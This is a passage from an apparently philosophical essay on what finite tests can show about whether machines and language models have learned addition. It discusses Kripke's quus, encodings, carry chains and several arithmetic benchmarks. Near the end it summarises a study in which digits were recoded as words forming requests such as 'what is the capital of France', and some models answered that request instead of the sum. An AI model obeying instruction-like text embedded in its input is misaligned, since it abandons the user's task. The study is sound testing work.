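W. V. Quine saw no need for such a requirement. He argued that any sequence of the right form will do, because we can always explain "there are n apples" as a pairing between the apples and the numbers below n, starting from 0. Benacerraf disagreed and held that the explanation of counting is part of the account of number. He distinguished reciting numbers in order, as a patient does while the anaesthetic takes effect, from counting marbles. Someone can learn to recite without learning to count marbles, but not the other way round.

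This requirement does not separate Ernie from Johnny, since both can count, and it does not separate plain arithmetic from a recoded copy. Suppose an engineer connects a camera to the recoded machine so that it applies ⊕ 1 once for each apple. For three apples, the internal state goes from 0 to 1, 2 and then 5, which the decoder prints as 3. But if the engineer instead attaches a ready-made counter that supplies the state 3 directly, the decoder prints 5. A counting test can therefore detect a copy only if some input or output bypasses the recoding.

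Frege's demand excludes a machine that has the structure of the numbers but can't apply it to anything, and a machine with plain internal numbers could fail it too. Whether such a machine has learned arithmetic depends on whether one accepts the demand. Wright supports it by pointing out that children typically learn arithmetic through its applications. Samuels and Snyder think the developmental evidence supports this claim, but they doubt that it justifies the demand or shows that counting is the primary use. Their doubt seems reasonable, because someone who mastered sums first and counted apples later might end up with the same understanding as everyone else.

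### Putnam's permutation argument

Another possible difference is that when we write "3" we mean the number three, whereas a machine with a rearranged copy means something else or nothing. Hilary Putnam's permutation argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) makes this difference harder to defend. If we permute the objects in the world, let each name refer to the object that replaces its usual referent, and adjust the predicates to match, every true sentence stays true. In Putnam's example, "cat" and "mat" receive new meanings under which they apply to cherries and trees in the actual world, yet "a cat is on a mat" keeps its truth value in every possible situation.

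Suppose "3" refers to five, "5" refers to three, and "+" refers to ⊕, the operation we get by swapping three and five throughout the addition table. Then "1 + 2 = 3" means that 1 ⊕ 2 is five, which is true. We can reinterpret multiplication, "less than" and "the number of apples" in the same way. So no number of sentences that a speaker accepts can show that "3" refers to three.

The argument applies to people as much as to machines. If it succeeds, indeterminate reference is no objection to the machine, since our own words have the same problem. If it fails, something other than the truth of our sentences must fix what our words refer to, and we can ask whether the machine has that too. A common suggestion is that causation fixes reference, so "cat" refers to cats because cats, not cherries, lead us to use the word. Putnam answered that the word "cause" can be reinterpreted along with the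 rest. David Lewis objected that the causal theory requires a causal connection to exist, which is different from requiring a sentence about causation to be true.

Lewis seems right about cats, but numbers don't cause anything. A causal account of "3" would have to rely on things that do have effects, such as groups of three apples or written numerals. In the recoded machine, the numeral 3 produces the state 5, and that state leads to correct answers to sums containing 3. If these connections determined meaning, the state would mean three. Benacerraf's structuralist needs no such account, since he already denies that number words have single referents. For him, a permutation that preserves every position preserves all of arithmetic.

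### Having a structure and using it

The example of the fence posts suggests that a system must also represent numbers, not merely contain something arranged like them. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, explains the difference by what a computation uses. Suppose a network's vectors for 1, 2, 3 and so on lie along a line in the same order as the numbers. The network represents that order through the relations between the vectors only if some later step depends on those relations. Mallory argues that attention, the mechanism by which a language model compares the vectors for different tokens, makes such relations available to the rest of the computation.

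The recoded machine meets this requirement. Its operation ⊕ works on the internal states, and its results depend on where those states fall in the rearranged order. The requirement excludes structure that is present but has no effect on the answers. It also gives a reason to distinguish a machine that adds from one that looks up stored answers, even though the two could give identical answers on the same test.

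In reply to Corey Maley, Mallory concedes that isomorphism is too strict a condition for representation. A homomorphism also preserves operations or relations, but it can match several elements of one structure with the same element of another. For example, a model might have separate internal states for "7" and "seven" and handle both correctly in sums. The states would not match the numbers one-to-one, but it would be strange to deny for that reason that the model represents seven. A system may therefore do arithmetic correctly without containing a strict isomorph of the numbers.

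Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, survey other theories of representation. Some require an internal state to carry information about what it represents, others require it to have the right effects, and others require training or evolution to have selected it for its role. They argue that language models meet these conditions, although much of their evidence is about things other than arithmetic, such as the positions of pieces on a game board. In the recoded machine, the state 5 carries the information that the input was the numeral 3 and causes the answers that are right for three. If the machine had been trained, training would have selected this state because it produced right answers to sums containing 3. All of these theories therefore support saying that the state represents three rather than five.

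### Multiplying by addition

A copy can also match one operation with a different one, such as multiplication with addition. On a slide rule, each number x is marked at a distance from the start proportional to log x, the power to which 10 must be raised to give x. On a scale one metre long that runs from 1 to 10, the mark for 2 is at 30.1 cm and the mark for 3 is at 47.7 cm. To multiply 2 by 3, the user lays these two lengths end to end and reads off the mark at 77.8 cm, which is 6. Two ordinary rulers used in the same way would add the numbers, because their marks are evenly spaced.

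The whole numbers modulo 7 allow something similar. The powers of 3, starting with 3⁰ = 1, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. They include every non-zero number, so 3 is called a generator, and each of these numbers has an exponent, called its discrete logarithm.

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

To multiply 2 by 6 modulo 7, a machine can look up their exponents as powers of 3, which are 2 and 3, add them to get 5, and find the number with exponent 5, which is 5. This is correct because 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 5 on division by 7. The powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so the machine adds exponents modulo 6. For 4 × 5, the exponents 4 and 5 add up to 9, which reduces to 3, and the number with exponent 3 is 6.

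The machine multiplies modulo 7 if we consider its input and output numerals. Its middle step adds modulo 6 if we label the states by their exponents, but multiplies modulo 7 if we label them with the numbers they encode. These descriptions are compatible because multiplication of the non-zero numbers modulo 7 is isomorphic to addition modulo 6. A behavioural test can establish that the machine as a whole multiplies, but it can't determine which labels to use for the states inside.

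A behavioural test can't even show which exponents the machine uses. The number 5 is also a generator modulo 7, and with it the exponents of 2 and 6 are 4 and 3. Their sum is 7, which reduces to 1 modulo 6, and 5¹ is again 5.

This freedom has limits. Zero is not a power of 3, so the machine needs a separate rule for multiplying by zero. And if a machine can only add natural numbers internally, no one-to-one encoding lets it multiply all positive whole numbers. Suppose the encoding sends 2 to m and 3 to n. If adding codes corresponds to multiplying numbers, then 2ⁿ and 3ᵐ both have the code m × n, although they are different numbers. (Neither m nor n can be 0, because then 2 and 4, or 3 and 9, would share a code.) The slide rule avoids this problem because lengths need not be whole numbers.

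### Encodings that do the work

Even a simple machine can compute different functions under different encodings. Rescorla (2007), in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, considers a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, that doubles a row of strokes. If n strokes stand for n, the machine computes 2n. Some textbooks use n + 1 strokes for n, so that zero is written as one stroke, and the same machine then computes 2n + 1. Others use n + 1 strokes for an input but n strokes for an output, which gives 2n + 2. For an input of 3, the three encodings give 6, 7 and 8.

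*Deviant Encodings and the Turing Definition of Computability* (Copeland and Proudfoot, 2003) describes several stranger encodings that enable Turing machines to solve the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no machine can do this under the usual encodings. To see how an encoding could get around his proof, suppose we give even code numbers to the programs that stop and odd ones to those that don't. A machine could then answer by checking whether the last digit of the code is even. But no general procedure could find the code for a given program, because finding that code would already solve the halting problem.

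Copeland and Proudfoot conclude that any definition of computability in terms of Turing machines needs a way to exclude these encodings. Shapiro had proposed one in 1982, and he and his colleagues defend it in their 2022 paper. On this proposal, a notation for the natural numbers is acceptable if a program can turn the numeral for any number into the numeral for the next one, because people need to write and read the numerals they use, and they count by going from each numeral to the next. This excludes, for instance, a notation in which even numerals stand for the codes of all true sentences of arithmetic and odd numerals for all other numbers. Benacerraf had set a similar condition on the numbers themselves, that we can work out which of two is greater, but he later withdrew it.

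Rescorla objects that explanations of computability become circular if they rely on a computable connection between numerals and numbers. Copeland and Proudfoot (2010), in *Deviant encodings and Turing’s analysis of computability*, defend Turing against this charge. They propose that any numerical calculation a person can carry out could also be done with strokes. Shapiro and colleagues argue that this amounts to the same restriction as Shapiro's if we ignore limits of time and paper. Shapiro's test seems to avoid part of the difficulty, because the program it requires turns strings of symbols into other strings, and Rescorla accepts Turing's account of those operations. The test still needs a reason for treating the step to the next number as basic, which Shapiro and colleagues find in counting. Brauer, in *The dependence of computability on numerical notations*, instead accepts that what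 is computable depends on which notations we can use.

None of this excludes the copy with 3 and 5 exchanged. Its relabelling is computable, so its notation is acceptable by Shapiro's standard. Any encoding passes a test that covers only finitely many numbers, because a program can store the whole encoding as a table.

For a real machine, it is more useful to ask how much of the calculation the encoding and decoding perform. If a machine's middle step only puts 347 and 231 side by side, and the decoder works out 578, then the machine as a whole adds but its middle step does not. Discrete logarithms are a less artificial example. For suitably chosen primes with hundreds of digits, adding two exponents is trivial, but finding them is so difficult that some encryption methods depend on it. A researcher who found only the addition in a machine that did both would miss the hard part of its calculation.

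### What a physical device computes

More generally, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) argue in *The Indeterminacy of Computation* that, except in special cases, a device's physical behaviour does not determine what it computes. The earlier binary adder with its voltages reinterpreted is one example. In the 1950s, the engineer Ralph Slutz noted that a single electronic gate can count as an AND gate (which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1) or an OR gate (which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1), depending on how we read its voltages.

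*On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* separates two sources of this problem. We may group a device's physical states in different ways, or agree on the groups but interpret them differently. For example, suppose a gate has low, middle and high voltages. It outputs low when both inputs are low, high when both are high, and middle otherwise. The gate is an AND gate if only high counts as 1, because the output is then 1 only when both inputs are, but it is an OR gate if middle and high both count as 1. Swapping the labels 3 and 5 is a change of interpretation, whereas treating the states for "7" and "seven" as the same number is a choice about grouping.

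Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, settles such cases. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, argues that the answer can depend on what the device's states are about. Frances Egan's *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* discusses his example of a system that controls a mechanical arm. We would call the system an OR gate in a setting where the arm moves if either of two sensors is active, and an AND gate in a setting where it moves only if both are. Egan regards content as a gloss we add to a computational description, while Shagrir thinks it helps determine which function the system computes. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, appeal instead to the function a system serves in its wider surroundings.

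These disagreements matter less for the answers a language model prints. People already use "3" and "5" in fixed ways to calculate and count, so a tester doesn't have to choose how to interpret the output. The indeterminacy affects claims about what happens between input and output, such as the claim that a particular layer adds.

Even there, some descriptions may have better support than others. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue in *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science* that scientists can choose between computational descriptions for the same kinds of reasons that they choose between physical hypotheses. Errors can be evidence for one description over another. On the metre-long slide rule, reading one millimetre too far turns 2 into about 2.005 and 8 into about 8.018, so the error grows in proportion to the answer. On two ordinary rulers, the same slip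 would produce the same size of error everywhere. Someone who saw only the answers could therefore have grounds to suspect that the device adds logarithmic lengths. A recoded machine that makes no mistakes provides no evidence of this kind.

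## What a finite number of correct sums can support

Unlike the recoded machine, a machine with a deviant rule gets at least one sum wrong. But a test can include only finitely many sums, and infinitely many deviant rules agree with addition on every sum in the test.

### Kripke's quus

Kripke introduced quus in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant quus, which has this definition:

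x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

Kripke's function "quus" gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. If you have only ever added numbers below 57, your past answers fit quus as well as they fit addition, and if you meant quus, you should now answer 5 when asked for 68 + 57. If you have added larger numbers, the sceptic can raise the threshold.

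The sceptic challenges you to name a fact about yourself that made it true that you meant plus. According to the lecture notes *Kripkenstein*, this fact must rule out quus and explain why you were so sure of 125. Your past answers don't rule out quus, and neither do instructions you once gave yourself. If you say you learned to add by pushing two heaps of marbles together and counting the result, the sceptic suggests that by "count" you meant "quount". Quounting agrees with counting except that it gives 5 for any heap made from two others if one of them had 57 or more marbles. Kripke endorsed neither this argument nor the solution he found in Wittgenstein, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out. He presented the argument as it had struck him.

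Kripke's sceptic asks which rule you meant by "+", and Kripke lets you cite any fact in reply, including facts about your mind. Someone testing a machine usually wants to know instead which rule its answers give us reason to expect it to follow in future. The tester can take the ordinary meaning of "+" for granted and mark 5 as a wrong answer to 68 + 57. There is also a definite fact about what the machine will print when given that sum, even if nobody has asked it yet.

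### Tanswell and Berg on language models

Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, apply the question about evidence to language models. They imagine a future model so reliable that mathematicians trust its proofs. Because its training data were finite, it must extrapolate to new cases, and it may do so in a way nobody intended. They don't assume that models follow rules. If a random number generator happens to print 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, its output accords with the rule "add 2" even though the generator isn't following it.

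The deviation can also occur with small numbers. In one of their examples, a model treats 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on the 1,389th line of a proof, where it gives 5. A language model's input is all the preceding text, so the same sum in a new place is, strictly speaking, a new test.

Tanswell and Berg grant that we could become almost completely certain that such a model was using the right concepts. They object that this certainty would only be probabilistic, like the certainty we get from the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers. Each round uses a random number, and a number that isn't prime passes a round at most a quarter of the time. The chance that such a number passes 20 rounds is below one in a trillion, but mathematicians still don't count passing as a proof that a number is prime. This objection matters less to a tester who would be satisfied with a high probability.

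People also learn from finitely many examples, which is an obvious objection to Tanswell and Berg's argument. They reply that the argument is targeted rather than sceptical, because it needs a positive reason to expect deviation. People have similar biology and culture, and long experience shows that they rarely extrapolate differently and that we can easily correct them when they do. Models lack this shared background and already make strange, unpredictable mistakes. The difference is even greater if people don't learn concepts by extrapolating from examples at all.

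This reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on how models behave, and that can change. Tanswell and Berg note that GPT-3.5 was unreliable beyond three-digit calculations and that recent models do much better. They also say that past reliability is no guarantee of future reliability. But our long experience of other people is also a record of past reliability. If that record supports trust in people, a similar record should support some trust in a model. The record would have to cover cases where deviation is likely, and it might not carry over to a newly trained model.

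### Replies to the sceptic

The most discussed philosophical reply appeals to dispositions. Even if you had never considered 68 + 57, you would have answered 125 if asked, and perhaps that is why you meant plus. Kripke objected that people are also disposed to make mistakes, and that some numbers are too large for anyone to take in. A defender can say that you would give the right sum with unlimited memory, time and attention. Kripke answered that nobody knows what such a person would say. If we stipulate that this person would still add correctly, we have assumed what we wanted to explain.

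A tester can investigate a machine's dispositions more easily than a person's, by copying the machine and running the copy on any sum it can take as input. But this only produces more answers to particular sums. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) make a similar point in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* when they ask how anyone would know that a disposition is for plus rather than quus.

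Another reply is that addition is simpler than quus, which needs an extra clause. Kripke thought this missed the point, because simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses only if there is a fact for them to be about, and the sceptic denies that there is one. For the tester there is such a fact, so simplicity can count as evidence, but we have to rely on it heavily. Suppose that, because addition is simpler, we start out thinking it a thousand times more probable than a version of quus with a threshold of one million. Both hypotheses predict the same answer to every sum below a million, so by Bayes' theorem addition will still be a thousand times more probable after any number of correct answers to such sums. The test eliminates hypotheses that predicted different answers, but it doesn't change the odds among those that remain.

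Those odds depend on what a network is likely to learn, which may differ from what is simple to write down. Many language models print an answer's leading digit first, before the digits that determine the carries. For such a model, a rule that ignores carries from distant columns may be easier to learn than addition.

David Lewis suggested that some properties are more natural than others, and that our words tend to refer to the natural ones. Addition is plausibly more natural than quus, so "plus" would mean addition. Because naturalness in this sense doesn't depend on language, the proposal avoids the problem that someone whose basic vocabulary included "quus" might find addition the more complicated of the two. But even if Lewis is right about meaning, we would need a separate reason to think that training, which adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on examples, favours natural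 functions.

In the solution that Kripke found in Wittgenstein, a community says that someone means plus if their answers agree with its own often enough, and corrects them when they don't. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) concludes that a machine can match the regularities of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because it doesn't take part in a practice of correcting and justifying answers. Barman and colleagues similarly contrast a speaker, who remains answerable to other people, with a model under test, which is checked only against a fixed set of past judgements.

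If *Asymmetric Communication* is right, neither a test nor an examination of a model's internals could establish that the model follows the rule unless the model also took part in the practice. It isn't obvious that models don't take part, since people correct them during training and complain about their mistakes afterwards. Either way, the practice explains why 125 is the correct answer, but we can't use it to predict what a given machine will print.

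### What n correct answers show

Statistics gives a more definite result if the tester picks the sums at random. Suppose a machine gets a fraction p of all the sums in some range wrong. The chance that it gets n independently chosen sums all right is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent when n × p is 3. So if all n answers are right, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate in that range is below 3/n. This limit is 1 per cent for 300 correct answers and 0.003 per cent for 100,000.

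The limit applies only to sums chosen in the same way as those in the test. The operation ⊕, which comes from exchanging 3 and 5, differs from addition on almost 4 per cent of sums with operands from 0 to 99. A test of 100 random sums from that range would miss the difference only about 2 per cent of the time. With operands from 100 to 999, the two operations always give the same answers, so no number of random sums from that range would reveal the difference.

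A tester also cannot solve this problem by choosing from all the natural numbers with equal probability, because no such choice is possible. The probabilities must add up to one, but they would add up to infinity if every number had the same positive probability, and to zero if every number had probability zero. Any random procedure must therefore favour some numbers over others. For any such procedure, there is some N so large that fewer than one sum in a billion has an operand of N or more. A version of quus with threshold N would pass almost every test from that procedure.

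### Long carries

Real deviant rules are less arbitrary than quus. In written addition, a pair of digits that sums to 9 creates no carry but passes on any carry it receives. In 147 + 255, the units sum to 12 and send a carry to the tens. The tens digits, 4 and 5, then make 10 instead of 9 and send a carry to the hundreds. A run of such pairs can pass a carry across the whole sum. Charles Babbage studied carry chains for decimal adding machines in the nineteenth century, and *Mathematical Modeling of General Inaccurate Adders* (2016) describes them as the fundamental issue in designing fast adders.

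Carries that pass through more than one column cause trouble for language models. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found evidence that Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B choose each digit by looking only at its own column and the one to its right. In 147 + 255, the first digit of the answer is 3 or 4 depending on a carry from the units, so a model that considers only the hundreds and tens has to guess. On random three-digit sums, without a worked example in the prompt, Gemma got the first digit right 97.1 per cent of the time and Mistral 94.6 per cent.

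The paper predicts 97.4 per cent accuracy for a model that looks one column ahead, but that figure is correct only if the 19 possible sums of two digits are equally likely. Random pairs of digits sum to 9 one time in ten, so a model that guessed in those cases would be right about 95 per cent of the time. Better evidence comes from five sets of 100 sums, each set with a different pattern of carries. Both models often got the first digit wrong in the two sets where the tens digits summed to 9, and did well in the other three.

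A network can also carry correctly across more digits and fail less often. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a single-layer network on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums of two five-digit numbers. It did well overall and could add 45 + 55 = 100, but not 445 + 555 = 1000, where the carry has to pass through two pairs of digits that sum to 9. They predicted this weakness from studying how the network worked, then confirmed it with a test. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) also found that almost all of a model's failures on 20-digit sums involved at least three carries, with two or more in a row.

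A much better model might fail only when a carry has to pass through ten or more successive pairs of digits that each sum to 9. The chance that ten given pairs of random digits all sum to 9 is 10⁻¹⁰. A carry must also enter the run, so the pair just to its right must sum to 10 or more, as 45 of the 100 possible pairs do. Two 20-digit numbers have ten places where such a run could start, so the model would fail on about one random sum in 2.2 billion. The table compares it with models that fail on shorter runs.

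| Successive 9s at which the model fails | Random 20-digit sums it gets wrong | Chance that 100,000 random sums all miss the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1 in 15,000 | 0.1% |
| 6 or more | 1 in 160,000 | 53% |
| 7 or more | 1 in 1.7 million | 94% |
| 10 or more | 1 in 2.2 billion | 99.995% |

After 100,000 correct answers, the tester can correctly conclude that the error rate on such sums is probably below 0.003 per cent. Yet a single well-chosen sum would expose the fault:

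27,183,640,915 + 72,816,359,085 = 100,000,000,000

The units digits sum to 10 and every other pair of digits sums to 9. A model that drops the carry after nine of those pairs would answer 90,000,000,000. Changing the first number's last digit from 5 to 4 removes the carry and makes the answer 99,999,999,999, so a tester can use both sums to check that the model doesn't just print zeros whenever a row of pairs sums to 9.

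A tester who suspects a problem with carries can check them systematically. For 20-digit numbers, 190 sums are enough to cover every combination of where a carry starts and how far it travels. These sums would find a fault that depended only on those two things, but could miss one that also depended on the particular digits. The tester also has to think of carries in the first place. Quirke and Barez knew to test them because they had examined the model's mechanism.

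The numbers people add aren't random either. Adding one cent to a balance of 99,999,999.99 sends a carry through ten 9s. A fault that almost never appears in random tests could therefore be more common in use, and the 3/n limit wouldn't account for that.

### Machines and people that run out

If learning addition meant being able to answer every sum correctly, nobody would have learned it, because no person or physical machine can handle every sum. A standard 64-bit adder works with whole numbers up to 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 and returns 0 if we add 1 to that. Tanswell and Berg report that Google's calculator gave 0 for 999,999,999,999,999 minus 999,999,999,999,998 because of the way it stored large numbers. People lose their place in long sums, and a sum with enough digits would take longer than a lifetime to finish.

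We could require correct answers only up to some limit, as schools do. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* calls the result an operational guarantee, as opposed to a philosophical one. A nine-year-old who can multiply four-digit numbers perfectly passes the exam without having to multiply a six-digit number by an eight-digit one. But a machine that computes quus with a threshold above the limit would pass too. When we say that the child has learned to multiply, we usually mean more than that she gets the exam questions right.

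When we say that someone can add, we seem to mean that she has a method that would keep working if she had more time, paper and patience. This idealisation makes sense for a 64-bit adder. Engineers can build one from 64 identical stages, each of which adds two binary digits and a carry, and a 65th stage of the same kind would double the range. It doesn't work the same way for a machine that computes quus by first comparing its operands with 57, because extra stages would not remove the comparison. Kripke objected that real machines also break down, and that only the designer's intentions determine what counts as a breakdown. Nobody designed the method inside a trained network, although its trainers may have intended the network to add.

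The pattern of errors can provide some evidence about the method. A person who gets each column right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, will get about 82 per cent of 20-digit sums right and 37 per cent of 100-digit sums. Her slips will fall in different columns, and she'll often correct them on a second attempt. A network with a limited carry always fails in the same way on the same kind of sum. Barman and colleagues argue that a model with the right rule should deteriorate gradually as the numbers get longer, and they take the sudden collapse of the models they studied as a sign that those models had not learned the rule. This inference is not secure, because a 64-bit adder also fails suddenly, at a limit set by its size.

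Barman and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-32B a rule for adding one column at a time and asked it to record every step. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those came with a correct record. So a correct answer doesn't show that the model carried out the rule it was given. Even a perfect record would be weaker evidence than it seems, because a model's written reasoning is simply more output, as *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* points out.

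The imaginary model that carries through only nine 9s could be described as having learned addition but being unable to carry far enough, or as having learned a different rule. Both descriptions predict the same answer to every sum, so to choose between them a researcher has to know how the model handles carries internally. If repeating a part that the model already has would let it carry further, the first description seems better, as it does for the 64-bit adder. The second seems better if the model has separate machinery for each length of carry up to nine and nothing that could continue to ten.

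## Tests of language models with arithmetical laws, new symbols and longer numbers

A tester learns little about a model's method by setting more sums of the same kind, and can learn more by changing the form of the question. Someone who can add should give the same answer to A + B and B + A, should be able to add in a new notation after learning its symbols, and should not do better on long numbers than on short ones. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested language models on all three points and concluded that the models rely on familiar patterns of text and have not grasped the rules of addition. The newest model they tested dates from early 2025.

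The data consist of 100,000 sums of two whole numbers below 2⁶⁴, which has 20 digits. They include every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, random pairs of equal length from 3 to 20 digits, and additional pairs of large numbers. When the sums were written in ordinary digits, the 12 leading models got between 73.8 and 99.8 per cent of them right. Some smaller models in the paper did much worse.

### The same sum in both orders

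Every sum in the data also appears with its numbers in the opposite order, which gives 50,000 pairs. The researchers gave a model each sum ten times. They counted a violation of commutativity if the model got one order right and the other wrong in at least five of the ten runs or, on a stricter count, in all ten. They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token.

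On the looser count at temperature 0, three small models violated commutativity in 15 to 27 per cent of the pairs. But low accuracy alone would produce violations. Suppose a model gets a fraction p of sums right, and its mistakes on A + B are independent of its mistakes on B + A. It will then get A + B right and B + A wrong in p(1 − p) of the pairs, even if it treats the two orders the same way.

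| Model | Sums correct | Violations from independent mistakes, p(1 − p) | Violations counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 33% | 22% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 14% | 15% |

This comparison is rough, because the accuracies come mostly from runs at temperature 0.7, but it suggests that a special failure of commutativity explains few of the violations. The two thresholds should give the same count, because ten runs at temperature 0 should be identical, yet Llama 3 8B has 11,918 violations under the looser threshold and 4,783 under the stricter one. Something other than the temperature must have varied between runs.

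The strict count at temperature 0.7 is better evidence. For 1,771 pairs (3.5 per cent), Llama 3.3 70B got one order right and the other wrong in all ten runs. Random slips would almost never produce this, so the order of the numbers must have affected its answers to those pairs. Llama 3 8B is much less accurate but had only one such pair. A weak model can do well on this measure simply because its answers vary from run to run.

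Perfect scores wouldn't have shown that the models add, because many other operations are commutative. In *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, Chang, Lin and Wu (2024) designed training data for an extreme example, an invented operation whose results are random except that reordering the inputs or inserting a zero never changes them. A model could learn both laws from such data without learning any arithmetic.

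### Letters in place of digits

Yan and colleagues tested representation invariance, meaning unchanged performance when other symbols replace the digits one-to-one. They made ten mappings from digits to symbols. In the one they print, the letters u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c stand for the digits from 0 to 9, so 1996 + 126 = 2122 becomes dcce + dae = adaa. The prompt lists the sum of every pair of letters, such as v + v = du, with instructions for adding column by column and two worked examples, but it doesn't state which digit each letter stands for.

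Accuracy fell sharply for every model that took this test. The table gives a selection, including one "distilled" model, a version of Llama trained further on solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. (Reasoning models learn to write out a long chain of working before they answer.)

| Model | Correct with digits | Correct with letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
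| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 99.2% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96.1% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.2% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 0.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy with symbols was 7.5 per cent. The paper's summary gives this as the maximum, but several other models did better, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got more than half the sums right. The paper reports no results with letters for DeepSeek-R1 itself or for OpenAI's o1-preview.

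These scores count an answer as right only if every column is right. A model that gets 80 per cent of columns right, with independent mistakes, would get only 7 per cent of twelve-column sums right. So a fall from 99.8 to 7.5 per cent on whole sums could come from a fall from almost perfect to about 80 per cent on single columns. Scores were indeed lowest on the longest sums. Qwen2.5 7B got 29 per cent of letter sums with one to three digits right in one experiment and 55 per cent in another. In both experiments, it got less than 2 per cent of those with 13 or more digits right.

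The two conditions also differed in their instructions. With digits, a short prompt told the models to think step by step, whereas with letters they had to use a long table and follow a prescribed layout. A cleaner comparison would have used the same table and layout for both.

### What failure and success with new symbols would show

Yan and colleagues define a true grasp of addition as one that holds under new conditions, and by that definition most of these models lack it. But the definition combines the ability to work out sums in a familiar notation with the ability to recognise that a new notation has the same structure and apply the method to it. A cash register has only the first ability. We still say it adds, even though it has no keys for u, d and a.

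A low score with letters therefore shows that a model's skill did not transfer under the conditions of the test. This is evidence against the model having a general method it can apply to any notation explained to it. It doesn't show what the model does with digits, which could be column addition, a deviant rule or something else.

A high score would have ruled out the possibility that the model can only recall sums from its training data, because few of those texts can have used this code. It would have ruled out little else, because a model could work out from the table of letter sums which letter stands for which digit, as it could from an addition table in an unfamiliar script. It could then translate the sum into digits, add as usual and translate back, and any deviant rule in its decimal addition would also affect the letter sums. A machine that exchanges 3 and 5 internally would also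 pass, as long as its encoding and decoding included the translation between letters and digits.

To find out whether a model translates the symbols into digits, a tester could alter an entry in the table, for example so that a + d gives v instead of i. A model that follows the table would answer v, while one that translates would probably still answer i.

In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) made translation easy by telling the models which word or string of letters stood for each digit. They gave four models five sums with numbers of three to five digits, ten times in each condition. In the hardest conditions, the words for the digits and signs formed a request. For example, "34825 + 6071 =" became "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". The correct answer was 40896, in digits or in the new words.

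| Symbols | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless strings of letters | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Unrelated words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Words that form a statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Words that request a long answer | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Words that request a one-word answer | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

With meaningless strings, GPT-4o got 94 per cent right, compared with 9.6 per cent in the test by Yan and colleagues. Most of the gap is probably because this test used shorter numbers and its prompt gave the digits directly. So whether GPT-4o can add in new symbols depends heavily on how long the numbers are and how the tester explains the symbols.

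The scores in the table fall between conditions even though the five sums were the same in each, so the models' ability to add digits can't explain the falls. The conditions differed in how strongly the words suggested another task. In the last condition, R1 answered the question about the words in 10 per cent of runs and made no attempt at the sum in another 16 per cent. These figures need checking, because each is based on only five sums, and the results for GPT-4o and R1 are identical in four of the five conditions.

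Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective*, propose measuring a model's dependence on particular symbols with a single score, its accuracy with the original symbols minus its accuracy with the replacements. The score is informative only alongside the two accuracies, because a model with a fully abstract method would score about zero, but so would a model that got everything wrong both times. In the results of Yan and colleagues, the difference is about 43 percentage points both for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which still got most of its letter sums right, and for Llama 3.1 8B, which got almost none right.

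### Longer numbers

Yan and colleagues report that many models' accuracy fell for numbers of four to six digits, rose for eight to ten, and then fell again. The models therefore differed both from a perfect calculator, which is equally accurate at every length, and from a person, who usually gets worse as numbers grow. Yan and colleagues infer that the models use different shortcuts for different lengths.

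Their detailed figures for Qwen2.5 7B support this less strongly than their description suggests. The model's accuracy falls from 99 per cent at three digits to 79 per cent at nine, stays there until thirteen, and then drops to 58 per cent at twenty, with no clear recovery at any point.

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models to add two random numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, and give only the answer. They used 100 sums at each length. Every model without a calculating tool became much less accurate as the numbers grew. GPT-5 did noticeably better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which suggests another reason why an accuracy curve might be uneven.

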